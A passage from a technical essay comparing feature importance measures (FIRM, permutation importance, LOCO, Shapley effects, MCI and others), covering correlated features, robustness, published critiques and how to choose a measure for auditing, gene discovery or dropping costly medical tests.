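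| Conditional permutation | (0.38, 0) | (0.095, 0.095) | (2, 1) |
| LOCO | (0.19, 0) | (0.0475, 0.0475) | (1, 0.5) |
| Shapley effects, conditional | (0.595, 0.405) | (0.475, 0.475) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| MCI | (1, 0.81) | (0.9025, 0.9025) | (1, 0.5) |
| DFI, standardised | (0.595, 0.405) | (0.475, 0.475) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The measures are on different scales. FIRM, Friedman's index and the spread of partial dependence have the units of the score, while most of the others have those units squared. The Correlation Impact Ratio has no units, and its neutral value is 0.5.

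### Where the measures differ

The measures differ largely in how they treat the other features when one feature changes. FIRM lets the others change with it, as they do in real data, while permutation importance, partial dependence and Friedman's index hold them fixed. Conditional permutation also holds them fixed, but gives the feature only values that are plausible alongside theirs. Shapley effects average over cases in which some of the other features are known and the rest change with the feature.

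Suppose a predictor's output is s = x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. FIRM and MCI give both features full importance. Shapley effects and standardised DFI give each feature half, while LOCO and conditional permutation give both zero. Permutation importance, partial dependence, Friedman's index, decorrelated LOCO and marginal SAGE give all the importance to x1, because the formula happens to use x1 rather than x2.

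A feature that the predictor doesn't use can still have importance under FIRM, the Correlation Impact Ratio, conditional Shapley effects, MCI and DFI, but not under the other measures.

### The argument from equal predictions

These differences are connected, because a measure that meets the condition against arbitrary choice can't depend on a predictor's scores for inputs that never occur. If two predictors give the same score for every input that can occur, the condition requires them to have the same importances, even though their formulas may give very different scores for other inputs.

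Because x1 and x2 are copies, the predictors s = x1 and s = x2 agree on every possible input, so each feature must have the same importance under both. If the measure treats features symmetrically, swapping the features must also swap their importances, so x1 and x2 must be equally important. Either both have positive importance, and an unused feature gets credit, or both have zero importance, although together they determine the score. FIRM, MCI, Shapley effects and DFI give both features positive importance, while LOCO and conditional permutation give both zero.

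To meet the condition, a measure must ignore impossible inputs and also change little when the predictions change little. Friedman's index fails the second requirement even when features are independent, because a steep but tiny ripple in the score can make a feature look important.

*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) studies this for Shapley values of individual predictions. With the conditional value function, a small mean squared difference between two predictors on real data guarantees a small difference between their explanations. With the marginal value function, the difference can be arbitrarily large, and even two formulas that make identical predictions can have different explanations.

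Marginal explanations are stable only under a stricter comparison of predictors that also includes shuffled rows, which combine feature values from different real rows. With two features, real and shuffled rows count equally. In Example A, the mean squared difference between the two predictors is 0.05 on real rows and 0.5 on shuffled rows, so the stricter comparison gives 0.275. The two predictors are not close by that standard, so explaining them differently is not arbitrary.

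Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) object in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that conditional Shapley values can also be manipulated where data are rare. For example, if an applicant shares an occupation with few others, changing the others' scores changes the average score for that occupation, which can change the explanation of the applicant's score even though the score itself stays the same. Measures for a whole data set are less vulnerable, because they weight each region by its probability. If someone adds 100 to the score of one input in a million, the standard deviation of the change is 0.1, so no FIRM value changes by more than 0.1.

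Whether a measure should ignore supposedly impossible inputs depends on its use. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues for ignoring them, extending Hooker and Mentch's criticism of extrapolation to Shapley values. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) builds this idea into a definition of robustness, which requires that a predictor's Shapley values change little when its outputs change only on inputs away from the data. But broken sensors and mismatched database records do produce supposedly impossible inputs, and someone preparing for them needs a measure that takes them into account.

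A measure that meets the condition in theory may not meet it in practice. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* points out that with many features, the cells for conditional permutation must be large to contain enough rows. Shuffling within such large cells may still produce unrealistic combinations of feature values.

### Three kinds of association

Ewald and colleagues compare measures by what they reveal about the data. They distinguish three questions that a doctor might ask about a biomarker:

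- Is it associated with the disease on its own?
- Is it associated with the disease once all the other biomarkers are known?
- Is it associated with the disease once some chosen set of other biomarkers is known?

The answers can differ in either direction. One bit of an exclusive-or is unrelated to the outcome on its own but determines it once the other bit is known. A noisy copy of the only relevant feature is informative on its own but adds nothing once the original is known. So no single score can be used to answer more than one of the questions. For the exclusive-or bit, a score that is zero exactly when a feature is uninformative on its own must be zero, while a score that is zero exactly when a feature adds nothing must be positive.

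Ewald and colleagues conclude that if a feature's conditional permutation importance is nonzero, the feature adds information to all the others, whatever the predictor. LOCO supports the same conclusion if both predictors are optimal. For association alone, they recommend leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI), which trains a predictor on one feature and measures how much better it does than a constant prediction.

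This comparison leaves out FIRM because FIRM doesn't use the outcome. But if the predictor is optimal for squared error, the average score given a feature's value equals the average outcome given that value, so LOCI equals the square of FIRM. FIRM then also answers the first question, except that it misses features that change the spread of the outcome without changing its average.

Permutation importance alone supports conclusions about a feature's association with the outcome only if the feature is independent of the other features once the outcome is known, which is a strong assumption. In one counterexample, x1 and x2 are identical and unrelated to the outcome, and the predictor is x1 − x2. Its output is always zero, the best possible prediction, yet shuffling x1 raises the squared error from 1 to 3.

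This explains much of the disagreement between permutation importance and LOCO in the bicycle-rental example. Both rank temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but only LOCO discounts information that features share. Ewald and colleagues conclude that the features with high LOCO values add information, while those at the top of the permutation ranking may only share information with others. The details are less clear because their later list of features identified by LOCO leaves out humidity and the number of days.

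A simulation with a known formula is more informative. The outcome was x4 + x5 + x4·x5 plus noise. The feature x3 was a near copy of x4, and x1 and x2 were near copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome. A linear model with pairwise products explained 99.7% of the variance on test data, but it contained the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. This term is close to zero on the original rows because x1 and x2 are nearly equal. When x1 is shuffled, the term alone raises the squared error by about 0.26, 25 times the model's original error. Permutation importance therefore marked both irrelevant features as relevant.

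Both x4 and x5 contain information that the other features lack, x4 because x3 is an imperfect copy of it. Ewald and colleagues report that only x5 does, and that LOCO and conditional permutation correctly identify it. The exact LOCO value of x4 is 0.02, compared with 2.01 for x5, so x4 is nearly invisible on a chart scaled to the largest value. But leaving out x4 would triple the smallest achievable error, from 0.01 to 0.03.

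### Defining the quantity before the procedure

Many surveys group measures by whether they perturb a feature, average it out or retrain the model without it. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that this grouping is misleading. They recommend choosing the theoretical quantity first, then a way to estimate it, and finally a statistical test that limits false discoveries.

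Their main example is the total Sobol index. They list seven formulas for it that cover all three procedures, including LOCO and half the conditional permutation importance. As printed, the first formula also includes the noise in the outcome, so it equals the others only if there is no noise. On the bicycle data, estimates from different procedures had similar values and rankings, but those that required retraining varied more. Therefore, after conditional permutation importance is halved, any difference between it and LOCO is mostly estimation error, while a difference between LOCO and permutation importance can be real.

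They then check each measure against their minimal axiom, under which a feature has zero importance exactly when it adds nothing to the others. The total Sobol index satisfies the axiom, but LOCI and conditional Shapley values do not. Marginal SAGE also fails it, although they say it doesn't. In Example B, the suppressor x2 improves the prediction but gets a marginal SAGE value of zero. Their proof shows only that a feature that adds nothing gets zero, not the converse.

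Their most controversial claim is that permutation importance also satisfies the axiom, and so detects what a feature adds to the others rather than what it reveals on its own. They reason that an optimal predictor ignores any feature that adds nothing, so shuffling that feature has no effect. Examples A and B partly support the claim, because they show that permutation importance can be zero for a feature associated with the outcome and positive for one that is not.

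The claim holds with unlimited data but can fail badly in practice. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the standard error of the coefficient of x1 is about 1.2 with the 7,000 training rows, so an estimate of 0.36 is unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 100 million rows. Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested their claim in a simulation where neighbouring features had a correlation of only 0.6, and permutation importance gave an irrelevant feature a value near zero.

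They also found that the year in the bicycle data had zero permutation importance but nonzero LOCI and conditional SAGE values. They take this as evidence that the predictor filters out uninformative features. But if their table also includes the number of days since the start of 2011, as Ewald and colleagues' does, that column determines the year. The zero would then show only that the predictor used the day count instead of the year.

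### Eighteen property tests

In *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method*, Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues (2023) ran 18 tests on 468 methods, including their own. Their method uses Shapley values to divide credit among features. The value of a set of features is how much knowing them shifts the target's distribution on average, as a fraction of the largest possible shift, so copies of a feature share credit.

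Their method passed all 18 tests. The best of the others passed 11, and 424 methods failed more than half. For example, 421 failed to give equal importance to features that contribute equally, and 369 changed the total importance when a new feature added no information.

These results are weaker evidence about the other methods than they seem, because the researchers took the tests from properties they had proved for their own method. Several tests require particular numbers, such as 0.5 for each bit of an exclusive-or. FIRM would fail that test, and it would also fail the test about the total, because it gives full importance to a copy of a feature. The collection's "firm" entries come from the vip package, so they use partial dependence. The tests also allow an error of 0.01 regardless of the scale of a method's output. One random forest gave the same feature an importance of 12.1 in one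 run and 11.4 in the next, so it could fail because of random variation alone.

A measure that gives every feature zero importance contains no information, but it would pass 10 of the 18 tests. One entry in the top 20, labelled "null", appears to be such a measure, and it passed 10. The best competing measures passed 11, only one more.

The method of Pries and colleagues needs discrete data, and it measures importance in the data without using a predictor, although an analyst can substitute a predictor's outputs for the target. It also needs many rows. Suppose five features each take ten values at random and are unrelated to the target. There are 100,000 possible combinations, so in a much smaller data set nearly every row is unique. Together, the features then appear to determine the target completely, and each gets an importance of 0.2.

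### Choosing a measure for a purpose

The purpose of the analysis is a better guide to choosing an explanation method than the method's year of publication or whether its output matches the user's intuition. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners chose mainly on superficial grounds like these.

An auditor can use permutation importance to see how a predictor's score would change if one entry on an application form changed, though some of the shuffled forms will be unrealistic. To check whether scores vary with a sensitive attribute that the designers left out of the predictor, the auditor needs a measure such as FIRM.

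US lenders have a further problem, since they must tell rejected applicants which attributes contributed to the decision. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who work for a lender, recommend the marginal value function when the model itself needs explaining, but warn that these explanations can change when the lender retrains the model, even if the predictions barely change. They propose clustering dependent features and explaining each cluster as a unit. If the clusters are independent of one another, the marginal and conditional versions give the same result. With clustered features, an applicant might learn that income mattered, but not which of five income entries did.

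**Finding associated variables.** LOCO is a poor choice for a biologist looking for every gene related to a disease, because it can give zero to a whole group of correlated genes. FIRM or LOCI is more suitable. Ewald and colleagues add that an ordinary test of independence between each gene and the disease may be enough, and it needs no predictor. FIRM is more useful than such a test when the interesting feature is a combination that the predictor stores in fragments, like the GATTACA motif. FIRM, LOCI and independence tests all miss genes that matter only in combination, unless the biologist tests the combination itself. MCI and Shapley effects can find such genes, but they take much more computation. An association does not show that changing the gene would change the disease.

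**Dropping costly measurements.** A hospital that wants to stop paying for a test needs to know how much accuracy it would lose, and LOCO measures that loss. FIRM could mislead the hospital, as the suppressor in Example B shows. Shapley values are not designed for this purpose either. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley axioms do not lead to a suitable set of features. Du and colleagues compare measures only on how they divide credit among dependent features, not on which features to keep.

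Even LOCO is reliable only for one removal at a time, because if two tests can replace each other, each looks dispensable while the other is present. The hospital should therefore recompute the importances after each removal, or evaluate groups of related tests together. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) automates the choice of groups by clustering correlated features into a tree. It measures the clusters' importance by conditional permutation and passes that importance down to smaller clusters, so that it doesn't vanish when features are strongly correlated.
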